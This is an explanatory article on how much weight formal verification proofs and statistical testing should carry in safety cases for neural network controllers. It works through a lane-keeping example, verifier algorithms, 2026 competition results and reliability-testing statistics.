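# Formal verification or testing: how much weight each deserves in the safety case for a neural network

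## What is being weighed, and who disagrees?

A neural network controller is a program that uses numerical weights to turn sensor readings into commands. Training sets those weights from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers build such controllers for cars, aircraft and robots largely because nobody knows how to write the rules. For example, no one can list the pixel patterns that amount to a lane marking in fog. The lack of written rules also makes the controllers hard to vouch for. An inspector can ask what each line of a conventional program is for, but a network consists of thousands or millions of numbers. Makers therefore rely on mathematical proofs about the network and records of tests as evidence, and researchers disagree about how much each should count.

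Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained a small lane-keeping network to steer a simulated car. Five times a second, the network receives a colour image of the road, 84 pixels wide and 28 high. It processes the pixel values through five layers containing 5,152 neurons (units that add up weighted inputs and pass the sum on if it is positive) and outputs a single number, the steering command. The car travels at a constant 20 miles an hour and has 0.67 metres to spare on either side before it leaves its lane.

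The network f takes an image x and outputs a steering command f(x). An open-loop property describes f(x) for one image at a time. A closed-loop property describes where the car goes, given that every command changes what the camera sees next. Whether a closed-loop property holds depends on the speed, the wheelbase and the road as well as on f.

### The safety case

Safety engineers set out their reasons for trusting a system in a safety case, or assurance case. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives a widely quoted definition of this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes the usual structure as a hierarchy, in which low-level claims rest on concrete evidence and then serve as evidence for the claims above them.

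For the lane keeper, the top claim might be that this version of the network keeps the car in its lane at 20 miles an hour on this highway, in clear weather or fog, on all but a tolerable fraction of trips. Much of the claim's meaning is in these qualifications. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assuring robots and similar machines, includes the system and model versions, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk in the top-level claim.

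Evidence about f supports only part of such a case. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) describe the safety case for a machine as a chain of links, including the software specification, the physical behaviour of sensors and actuators, and assumptions about the people involved. Each link needs its own justification. They prefer mathematical proof wherever it is possible, but accept that experts must judge some links by inspection. Rueß and Burton give the example of an automatic emergency brake, which is safe, roughly, if every braking manoeuvre that starts in a situation known to be safe also ends in one. But the brake acts on a model of its surroundings that a learned perception component helps to build. If that component misses a cyclist, the brake acts too late or not at all, even if its decision logic is faultless. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning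 in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) provide ready-made argument patterns for the part of the case about the learned component.

Assurance weight is how much a piece of evidence should raise confidence in a safety claim. Proofs and tests of the same network support different kinds of claims.

### Two forms of claim

Neither kind of evidence is meaningful without a specification, a precise statement of the property at issue, its input set and its assumptions. "Steers well in fog" is too vague to be one. For their specification, Ghalan and colleagues took two simulated images from each camera position along a route, one clear and one foggy, and considered every blend of the two, from no fog to full fog. These blends make up the input set. The property is that fog shifts the steering by no more than 1.2 percent of the steering limit, on average over the route.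 A sustained error of roughly that size would carry the car out of its lane.

Formal verification is the computation of a proof that such a property holds. Its result has the form

for all x in D, property P holds of f(x)

where D is the input set. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, state the general problem this way, with a precondition that picks out D and a postcondition that the output must satisfy. The most studied example is local robustness: D contains every input within a small distance ε of one given image, and P requires the network's decision to stay the same throughout.

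A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. Bound propagation, for example, pushes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer to get a range that the output cannot leave. That range may be wider than the true one, so the verifier can fail to prove a true property. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) write that cert(x) = 1 implies that the decision is stable around x, while cert(x) = 0 does not imply that it is unstable, so a failure to certify is weak evidence of danger.

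Statistical testing leads to a claim of another form:

with confidence 1 − α, the probability of failure under the operational profile is at most p

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet in use. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the sum of O(x), the probability of meeting input x, over all the inputs on which the system fails. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define pfd this way for a classifier in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, counting every wrong answer as a failure. They note that this matches the measure in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. In the statement, p is an upper bound on the probability that the system fails on the next input, and α limits the chance that an unlucky draw of test inputs has produced a bound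 below the true failure rate.

Suppose the images in D make up 90 percent of what the lane keeper will meet on the road. A proof over D doesn't cover the other 10 percent, so on its own it bounds the pfd at 0.1, and a test campaign that bounds the pfd at 0.001 is far better evidence for a claim about failure rates. If the claim is instead that no strength of fog in D ever pushes the steering past its tolerance, the test campaign cannot establish it, because a failure rate of one in a thousand still allows for an image in D that fails, and one such image would refute the claim. Which kind of evidence is stronger therefore depends on the safety claim, so someone must specify the claim first. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose to regulators that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before any measurement can count as a pass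 or a fail.

Much of what engineers call testing makes neither claim. In falsification, they search for an input or scenario that breaks a property. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists this as a separate task from estimating the probability of failure. A successful search shows that the system violates the property. Rueß and Burton observe that after an unsuccessful search, engineers usually have no stated level of confidence that the network is free of such inputs.

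If a system accepts only finitely many inputs, a tester can run all of them, and the record of those runs amounts to a proof. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) applies this method to aviation. The designer divides the input space into a grid, runs the network on every grid point and compares each output with a reference table. The result holds for every point on the grid. The method is impractical for camera images, because even a small image has far too many possible values.

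### Where the parties stand

Some researchers regard proofs as uniquely strong evidence because they cover every input in the set, including inputs that nobody has run. Kwiatkowska and Zhang hold that provable guarantees are essential wherever a wrong autonomous decision could cause serious harm. Jackson and colleagues reach a similar view about ordinary software, arguing that a program has so many possible states that tests reach only a tiny portion of them, and so "for high confidence, verification seems to be the only option". They call statistical testing the gold standard for many products, including medicines. They see its independence from the design as a strength, but also as a weakness, because the testing makes no use of what the designer knows about the product's structure or weakest points. In 2021, however, Jackson and colleagues doubted that anyone could verify a large perception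 network at any price, and proposed instead to verify a small monitor that checks the network's decisions.

Bensalem and colleagues think statistical evidence is the only realistic kind for learned components. On the "binary" view of safety, engineers work out exactly what a system can and cannot do, then operate it with confidence within the boundary of its safe behaviour. On the "probabilistic" view, engineers measure safety by observed frequencies, because in a complex learned system that boundary is hard to locate and may itself be blurred. Bensalem and colleagues favour the probabilistic view because the environment is open and changing, networks are too large to analyse exactly, and many of the properties people care about have no formal specification. They add that failures of neural networks are "too easy to find" for anyone to hope that a given network is perfect. They still propose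 a mathematical guarantee, of the form P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, for a network paired with a monitor that warns when an input looks risky. They concede that this is weaker than a guarantee of no failures, which they call infeasible in practice. Levy and Perl add that an outside assessor can sample a commercial network's outputs without seeing its weights, whereas the proof methods they discuss require access to the weights.

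Others treat verification and testing as complements. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a US National Science Foundation workshop held at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, which brought together researchers from formal methods, control theory and machine learning. It says that worst-case guarantees give strong assurance but scale badly and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees suit complex systems better, but they can miss rare events and depend on an input distribution that may shift. Testing carries no formal guarantee but remains crucial. The participants also worried that designing a system around exaggerated worst cases could make it so conservative that it is less safe. Ghalan and colleagues, though enthusiastic about proofs, also conclude that verification complements simulation. This view leaves open the hard question of how to combine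 the two kinds of evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking whether the pieces share assumptions or hold under different conditions.

The harshest criticism is that certificates mislead. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that a robustness certificate gives the distance within which a decision will not change, but does not show whether the decision was right. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition of local robustness does require the correct label, but nobody supplies one in use, so an input that an attacker has already altered can earn a certificate for the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues imagine a useless classifier that earns a certificate everywhere because it gives the same answer, with the same confidence, to every input. They fear "security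 theater", in which people who trust the certificate drop their other precautions. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) is milder in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, professing to like formal verification but objecting that many papers on it "substantially over-claim".

Four objections to giving proofs great weight recur across these positions: scale, weak specifications, undue confidence in the word "proof", and effort.

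One objection to formal verification is that verifiers fail on networks as large as those used in industry. Levy and Perl put the limit at a few thousand neurons for methods that search for an exact answer. Ghalan and colleagues bounded a network with 101,888 neurons, but they used a sound but incomplete method and a disturbance with only one adjustable number per image. The limit therefore evidently depends on the method and the input set as well as the neuron count.

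Even for a small network, a weak specification may lead a verifier to prove a property that has little to do with safety on the road. Most published proofs cover all small pixel changes to an image. Ghalan and colleagues point out that once the allowed changes are large enough to include a night-time view, they also include images that no camera could produce. Tests against a badly chosen property have the same problem.

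The worry about undue confidence is that people will read more into a result than it shows. In the verification literature, "certified" means only that a computed bound stayed under a threshold. Ghalan and colleagues state that it does not mean a vehicle is approved for road use, but a manager or passenger may well think it does.

Finally, the effort a method takes has to be weighed against what else the same time and money could achieve. Zargarbashi and colleagues start from randomized smoothing, a method that certifies an image by running the network on about 2,000 noisy copies of it. They replace the certification step, which takes 1,950 of those runs, with a single run, but accept a bounded average rate of false approvals. In one experiment on photographs, with that rate capped at 5 percent, the faster check approved 56 percent of the images, compared with 70 percent for the full method.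 Ghalan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their own computing times. Bounding the steering under one kind of disturbance took a few minutes on a graphics processor, about as long as simulating one drive. The bound covered every strength of the disturbance at each of 133 camera positions, whereas testing just ten strengths at each position would have required 10¹³³ combinations.

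## How does a proof about a neural network work, and how far does it scale?

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to verify on paper, and a verifier goes through much the same steps on a large one. Let x1 and x2 each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The property to prove is that y ≥ −0.5 for every permitted pair of inputs.

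### Bounds and cases

Bound propagation starts from the ranges of the inputs. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 does too. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU sets negative values to 0, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. The lowest possible y is the lowest h1 minus the highest h2, which is −1, and the highest is 2. The bound is sound because no input can produce a y outside [−1, 2]. But −1 is below −0.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

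y never actually comes near −1. That would require both h1 = 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0, and h2 = 1, which happens only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. The calculation went wrong because it treated h1 and h2 as if they could vary independently.

Splitting the problem into cases removes the error. The first neuron needs no split because x1 + x2 is never negative, so h1 is always x1 + x2. The second neuron needs one because the sign of x1 − x2 depends on the inputs. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and y = 2·x2. If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2. Neither expression can be negative, so y ≥ 0 everywhere, which is more than the property requires.

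Between crude ranges and a full split there is a middle course, which most modern verifiers take. Suppose the input z of an undecided neuron lies between l and u. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, bounds ReLU(z) from above by the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l), which touches the true curve at both ends. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, and therefore

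y ≥ x1 + x2 − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5 ≥ −0.5

This proves the property without any split, though the bound only just meets the threshold. If the property had been y ≥ −0.1, the straight-line bound would also have failed, and only the split would have worked. Other shapes give tighter bounds than ranges and straight lines, but they take longer to compute. Kwiatkowska and Zhang warn that with any of these methods the bounds can loosen from layer to layer, so the output range for a deep network may be too wide to be useful.

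### Branch and bound

Verifiers combine the two steps in a procedure called branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop over a list of subproblems that starts with only the original problem. The verifier removes a subproblem from the list and computes the lowest safety margin that its bounds allow. In the example, the margin is y + 0.5, and the crude ranges put its lowest value at −0.5. If the lowest margin is positive, that subproblem is finished. If it is negative, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and adds two subproblems to the list, one for each sign of that neuron's input. Both halves of the example have a lowest margin of 0.5, so the list empties and the proof is complete.

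Each split removes one source of approximation and usually tightens the bounds. If the verifier has fixed the sign of every neuron in a subproblem and the margin is still negative, no approximation remains, so the violation is real. Given unlimited time, the procedure always reaches an answer, which makes it complete as well as sound.

Each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, so n of them give 2ⁿ. Thirty undecided neurons allow about a billion sign patterns, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most searches stop far short of that, because a good bound can settle a huge block of patterns at once. Ren and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, on five image classifiers and report search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems, each needing its own bound computation. They save some of the work by jumping several splits ahead along a branch and then searching back for the point where the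 margin turns positive. Over 500 test problems, this cut the average time by 17 to 30 percent. That is useful, but where each further undecided neuron doubles the work, a 30 percent saving is too small to offset one more.

A better procedure is unlikely to avoid this growth entirely. In the 2017 paper that introduced the Reluplex solver, Guy Katz and co-authors proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

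The first half of the proof shows that a violation can be checked quickly given a short hint, which is the sign pattern of the neurons. As Ehlers explains, once the signs are fixed the whole network is linear, and the search for a violating input becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The second half shows that networks can encode a problem already known to be NP-complete, usually 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With true written as 1 and false as 0, this clause fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. With one such neuron per clause, the sum of their outputs is the number of failed clauses. A few more neurons rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The network then has a permitted input with output 0 if and only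 if the clauses have a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This result concerns the worst case and leaves open how hard any particular trained network is to verify. Even networks built from logic puzzles can be manageable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four of the competing tools solved all of them.

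### From one output to a whole drive

Everything so far concerns a single output of the network. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats verifying a controller together with the machine it steers as a separate problem, with its own competition, ARCH-COMP. This problem is harder because the result of each step is the input to the next, so errors in the bounds carry over from step to step.

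Suppose a car is e metres off the centre of its lane and its controller removes half the offset at each step, so the new offset is e − 0.5e. If the car starts within 0.1 metres of the centre, it is within about 3 millimetres after five steps. Crude bound propagation puts e within ±0.1 and the correction within ±0.05. It ignores that the correction always opposes the offset, so it adds the two ranges to get ±0.15. The range grows by half at every step. After five steps, which take one second at the rate of the lane keeper described earlier, it reaches ±0.76 metres, and that car has only 0.67 metres to spare. The verifier therefore cannot rule out that the car has left its lane, although every actual run brings it closer to the centre.

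Tracking formulas instead of ranges removes this error, as it did for h1 and h2. But real controllers have undecided neurons and real vehicles move along curves, and approximating either makes the bounds slightly looser. That looseness carries into the next step. Splitting into cases can remove it, but a network with n undecided neurons at each step can have nT of them over T steps, and so 2ⁿᵀ sign patterns. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound to such feedback systems, and its tool, CLIPPER, solves more of the 2025 ARCH-COMP problems than the best earlier discrete-time methods.

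Another approach is to find a set of safe states that no single step can leave, or a quantity resembling energy that falls at every step (a Lyapunov function). A proof about one step then covers every later step, so the engineer doesn't have to follow the machine through time. Ladner and colleagues included two groups of such problems in the 2026 competition, and α,β-CROWN found proofs for 74 of the 92 instances and violations in the other 18. The systems were small, though. One was a simplified flying robot whose state consists of six numbers, with a network of 275 parameters (adjustable weights). The others had states of two to six numbers and at most about 4,000 parameters. For the flying robot, the designers had also replaced the equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proof applies to that network and not to the original equations.

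### What the 2026 competition measured

Ehlers (2017) cited earlier work on networks of 6 neurons, and another study in which 26 neurons already strained the best available solver. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for open-loop problems, has measured progress since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool scores by proving the property or producing a counterexample within the limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, most of them with a single graphics processor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same machines and the same nominal cap of six hours for each set of problems, so the conditions have been stable. The number of ranked tools rose from seven in 2025 to thirteen in 2026.

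The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances on 467 networks, and the time limits averaged about 140 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, which might seem to inflate the figure. Without them it is still 91 percent. The results for individual sets vary much more:

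| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision-avoidance advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photo classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
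| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

*Results of α,β-CROWN, from Ladner and colleagues.*

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The verifier proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, yet it left 77 of 200 unsettled for transformers about two thousand times smaller. This is partly because a transformer multiplies its internal values together and passes them through curved functions, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is. The properties also matter, since some of those for the large network let only one pixel vary, whereas those for the transformers let every pixel vary a little.

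The choice of problems also affects the percentages. The teams that propose the benchmarks often discard instances that a simple bound can prove, as they did for the transformers and the 100-class photo classifiers, which lowers the success rate compared with an unfiltered set of images. They also choose networks that the tools have some hope of handling, which raises it. The 94 percent therefore describes performance on a selected set of problems and is not an estimate of the chance that a verifier would succeed on a manufacturer's own network. ACT, a tool that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. This result needs care because the designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, leaving little opportunity to catch a false proof.

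The results for one entrant, SuperSimple, show how much case-splitting contributes. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it as a baseline that never splits. It searches for a counterexample, then computes straight-line bounds, and stops if neither works. On a machine without a graphics processor, it settled 1,551 instances, nearly half as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN. But 1,007 of these were counterexamples, against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. The other 544 were proofs, little more than a quarter of α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Finding faults in networks already takes little computation, and most of the computation in verification goes into proving that there are none.

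A manufacturer could let a verifier run for weeks, far beyond the time limits that keep the competition affordable, but the extra time may help little. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, note that in the 2025 competition the number of instances solved by α,β-CROWN levelled off after about five minutes. An exponential search would be expected to level off like this, because in the worst case doubling the time lets it handle only about one more undecided neuron. Better algorithms have helped more than longer runs. The collision-avoidance problems originally took anywhere from seconds to days each, and some runs never finished. Three tools can now solve all 186, taking no more than about two minutes per problem.

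Building a verifier also takes less effort than it used to. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second, with 3,108 instances settled.

### Networks altered to suit the proof

Many of the networks in the competition are not ones an engineer would have chosen for the job. The transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60 percent of their test images correctly. The object detector is a version of YOLO, a well-known family of detectors, in which the designers replaced the main body with a much smaller network and shrank the image to 52 pixels square. On that version, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties. A safety case can use these proofs only if the vehicle runs the small network, and the maker then has to justify whatever that network fails to detect.

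The subtler remedy is to retrain the network. In certified training, the training program computes bounds on the network's outputs and penalises weights that make those bounds loose. This makes the network easier to verify but less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained this way, one of which had to resist changes of up to 2 steps in each pixel's brightness, on a scale of 255. It classified 84 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly, and the verifier could certify 66 percent as both correct and robust. When the same design had to resist changes of 8 steps, the certified share fell to 35 percent and accuracy fell to 57 percent, which is too low for the classifier to be a safety improvement, however strong its certificates.

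Even after such training, verification takes a lot of computing time. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 hit the limit, using about 35 days of computing without giving an answer. These timeouts also make it harder to compare how robust the networks are. One network was slightly more accurate than a narrower one (85 percent against 84) but had a lower certified share (60 percent against 66). The verifier timed out on 14 percent of the wider network's images and 7 percent of the narrower one's. If all the unfinished properties were true, the wider network would have the higher share, at 75 percent against 73. It is therefore unclear from these figures whether the extra width made the network more fragile or only harder to verify.

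Le and Cao found that the number of robustness proofs that succeed also depends on chance, because training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. They trained ten small networks, identical except for the seed, to recognise handwritten digits, and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4 percent accuracy. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove local robustness around the same 100 test images for every network, with five minutes for each image. The networks' accuracies were almost the same, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one size of perturbation, an average of 54 of the 100 images were certified per network, but the standard deviation was 29, and the best and worst networks differed by 83. On a second data set, photographs of the surface of Mars that may or may not show frost, the differences were smaller but still large,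 with a standard deviation of up to 12.

Le and Cao compare these numbers with the improvements reported in 11 papers that claim advances in certified robustness. The largest improvement was just under 10 percentage points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that some of the published progress may be luck. Their comparison is limited because they trained their own networks in the ordinary way, without any of the methods those papers use to make robustness more dependable, and seeds may matter less under certified training. They also tried one design and ten seeds per data set, and the largest spread appears at perturbation sizes where about half the images are certified, which leaves the most room for networks to differ. Still, these limitations are not enough to explain a spread of 29 points among networks that are indistinguishable in accuracy tests.

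A developer could respond by training ten networks and deploying the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the network on its test images. The certificates remain valid, since a proof about a particular network holds however that network was chosen, but the objection does undermine any inference from the certified images to new ones. Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was above 0.96 for the digits but below 0.5 for the Mars photographs, so a network that looked robust on one half of the photographs could easily be ordinary on the other. A safety case that moves from "robust around these 100 images" to "robust on the images the network will receive in use" needs statistics for that step, because the proof doesn't cover it. The developer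 also has to repeat the verification for every update of the software, because a new round of training produces new weights.

### Are controllers small enough?

Defenders of verification point out that the hard cases are image classifiers with thousands of inputs, while many controllers take only a few measurements, such as speed, distance and heading, and need only a small network. The competition results support this. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and 300 neurons each, and verifiers now handle them routinely. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from 400 to 800 sensor readings. One of the properties to verify is that the estimate moves in the right direction when the readings change. Seven tools settled all 62 instances. For components like these, scale is no longer a reason to do without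 proofs, at least for properties of a single output.

The reply runs into difficulty with cameras, because even the lane keeper's tiny images consist of 7,056 numbers each. Researchers have three ways to make a proof about such a controller feasible, and each narrows what the proof covers.

A proof may cover only very small changes to the input. In one set of problems from the 2026 competition, the tools had to prove that a network still recognises an object when the camera on an indoor robot moves slightly. The best tools proved 93 of 100 such properties, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far less than a real robot vibrates.

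They can also describe the images by a few numbers. An aircraft-taxiing controller in the competition steers by camera, and a second network placed in front of it generates runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that stand for changes in the surroundings. The combined network has about 200,000 parameters but only four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 of its instances. The fog study by Ghalan and colleagues uses the same idea, with one number for the thickness of the fog. This is the most promising route for vision, because a few numbers can stand for large and realistic changes. But the proof covers only the images that the generator produces, and whether a real camera would produce the same ones has to be checked empirically.

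The remaining way is to accept a weaker guarantee. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University that came fifth in 2026, proves what it can with exact or approximate bounds. For larger networks and inputs, its developers added a method that uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique based on a sample of the network's behaviour. This method scales better than the proofs, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

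## How much can statistical testing establish?

A guarantee that holds only with a stated probability can still be strong evidence of safety. Its strength depends on how low a failure rate the tests can rule out, which in the simplest case depends only on the number of tests.

### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose a lane keeper fails on a fraction p of its trips, and the trips are independent of one another. It completes one trip safely with probability 1 − p, and n trips in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If n safe trips would be very unlikely at a failure rate of p, then seeing them is a reason to believe that the true rate is lower. For a confidence of 1 − α, the tester needs

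(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, and therefore n ≥ ln(α)/ln(1 − p)

At 95 percent confidence (α = 0.05), ruling out a failure rate of 10⁻³ takes 2,995 tests without a failure, and ruling out 10⁻⁴ takes 29,956. For a small failure rate p, the formula gives about 3/p tests at 95 percent confidence and 4.6/p at 99 percent. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates these numbers for the reliability levels in IEC 61508.

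The formula includes no property of the network, so the same 2,995 tests suffice for a network with 300 neurons or one with 138 million parameters. The computation needed for a proof, by contrast, can double with each undecided neuron. The main attraction of statistical testing for learned components is that the number of tests does not grow with the network's size.

If one test fails, it takes about 4,740 tests in total to support the same bound that 2,995 tests support when none fail. This holds only if the developer leaves the fault in place, because repairing it produces a different program with no test record of its own.

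Engineers can feasibly run thousands of tests on a system that acts only on demand. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Littlewood (2000) recounts in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the assessors had results from intensive tests, but could not derive a failure rate from them because the tests did not represent real demands. The experts used their judgement to settle on one in 1,000, which a new analysis of the plant showed was enough. After licensing, engineers ran representative tests with roughly the 46,000 demands needed to support the original one in 10,000 figure at 99 percent confidence.

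Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that a continuously running system which has gone t₀ hours without failing has only an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours. One way to derive this is to start by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. The test record alone supports no more confidence than this, but someone with good prior grounds for confidence, such as a proof, could start from a more favourable belief.

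### The failure rates that aircraft need

Flight-critical systems have to meet far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, take a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

10/(−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. Even that is optimistic, because a test that stops at the first failure gives a very imprecise estimate. Ten billion hours without a failure would also fall short of 95 percent confidence, which takes three times as many.

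Developers usually repair a program and test it again, however, and the failure rate tends to fall with repeated repairs. Reliability growth models fit a curve to this fall and extend it to predict the failure rate of the latest version, so the developer need not test that version for as long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth, and the logarithms of the figures lay roughly on a straight line. But a flight controller that handles 10 inputs a second needs a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which is about eleven orders of magnitude lower. If the line continued that far, the developer would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the figure ranged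 from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The model saves so little because each repair makes the next fault harder to find. Littlewood gives figures for a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 seconds during debugging. This less than fourfold improvement took nearly twelve times as much testing in total. Users run into the frequent faults early, leaving a large number of rare ones. In a set of IBM products that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use, so removing any one of them barely changes the failure rate.

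For safety, Littlewood is more concerned that the latest repair may have introduced a new fault. The earlier history puts no limit on how bad that fault could be. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests since the repair. The case for caution is even stronger with a neural network, because the usual repair is more training, which can change every weight, whereas a programmer repairing ordinary code can identify the lines that stayed the same.

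Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, when Butler and Finelli assumed that few projects would test more than 10 copies of a costly fault-tolerant system. If 10,000 simulated copies each ran at 100 times real speed, 10¹⁰ hours of testing would take a little over a year. This would be a serious reply to Butler and Finelli for a small controller with a simple simulator. But detailed driving simulations run much more slowly. A bound of 10⁻⁹ would also depend on how accurately the simulator models events that happen once in a million years.

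### Less demanding uses

Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability figures much less demanding than 10⁻⁹ are useful too. Suppose an accident happens if a mechanical part C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. C fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and B with probability 10⁻². Analysts sometimes give the software an absurdly low failure rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C seem the part to improve. If testing can support only 10⁻² for the software, then A and B together fail with probability 10⁻⁴, which is a larger risk than C. An estimate within a factor of ten is enough to show which part to spend money on.

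Such estimates can be quick to produce. Ashmore's team tested a control algorithm already in service at 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine can run 4.61 million cases, enough for a bound of 10⁻⁶ at 99 percent confidence, in under eight minutes. But Ashmore concedes that the approach will not suit every program. For software that runs continuously, the same number of tests becomes 4.61 million hours of testing, which "is stretching the bounds of plausibility".

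Road vehicles fall between these cases. Human drivers in Michigan have about three crashes per million miles, so by the 3/p rule a driverless car would need to drive a million miles without a crash to show that it crashes less often. A large fleet can drive that far. Fatal crashes are much rarer, so showing that the car has fewer of them than human drivers would take hundreds of millions of miles. The company would also have to drive the car on public roads before it had this evidence of safety.

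### Importance sampling

The 3/p rule applies to tests drawn at random from the operational profile. Most such tests are uneventful, so a tester can save effort through importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for the excess afterwards.

Suppose glare from a low sun affects one trip in 1,000, and the lane keeper fails on one in 100 of those trips and on no others. The true failure rate is 10⁻⁵, and 10,000 ordinary simulated trips would probably show no failure at all. If the tester puts glare into half of them, the lane keeper will fail on about 50. Glare is then 500 times as common as in natural driving, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is (50/500)/10,000 = 10⁻⁵, the true rate. In general, if P(x) is the natural probability of a trip x and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure counts with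 weight P(x)/q(x).

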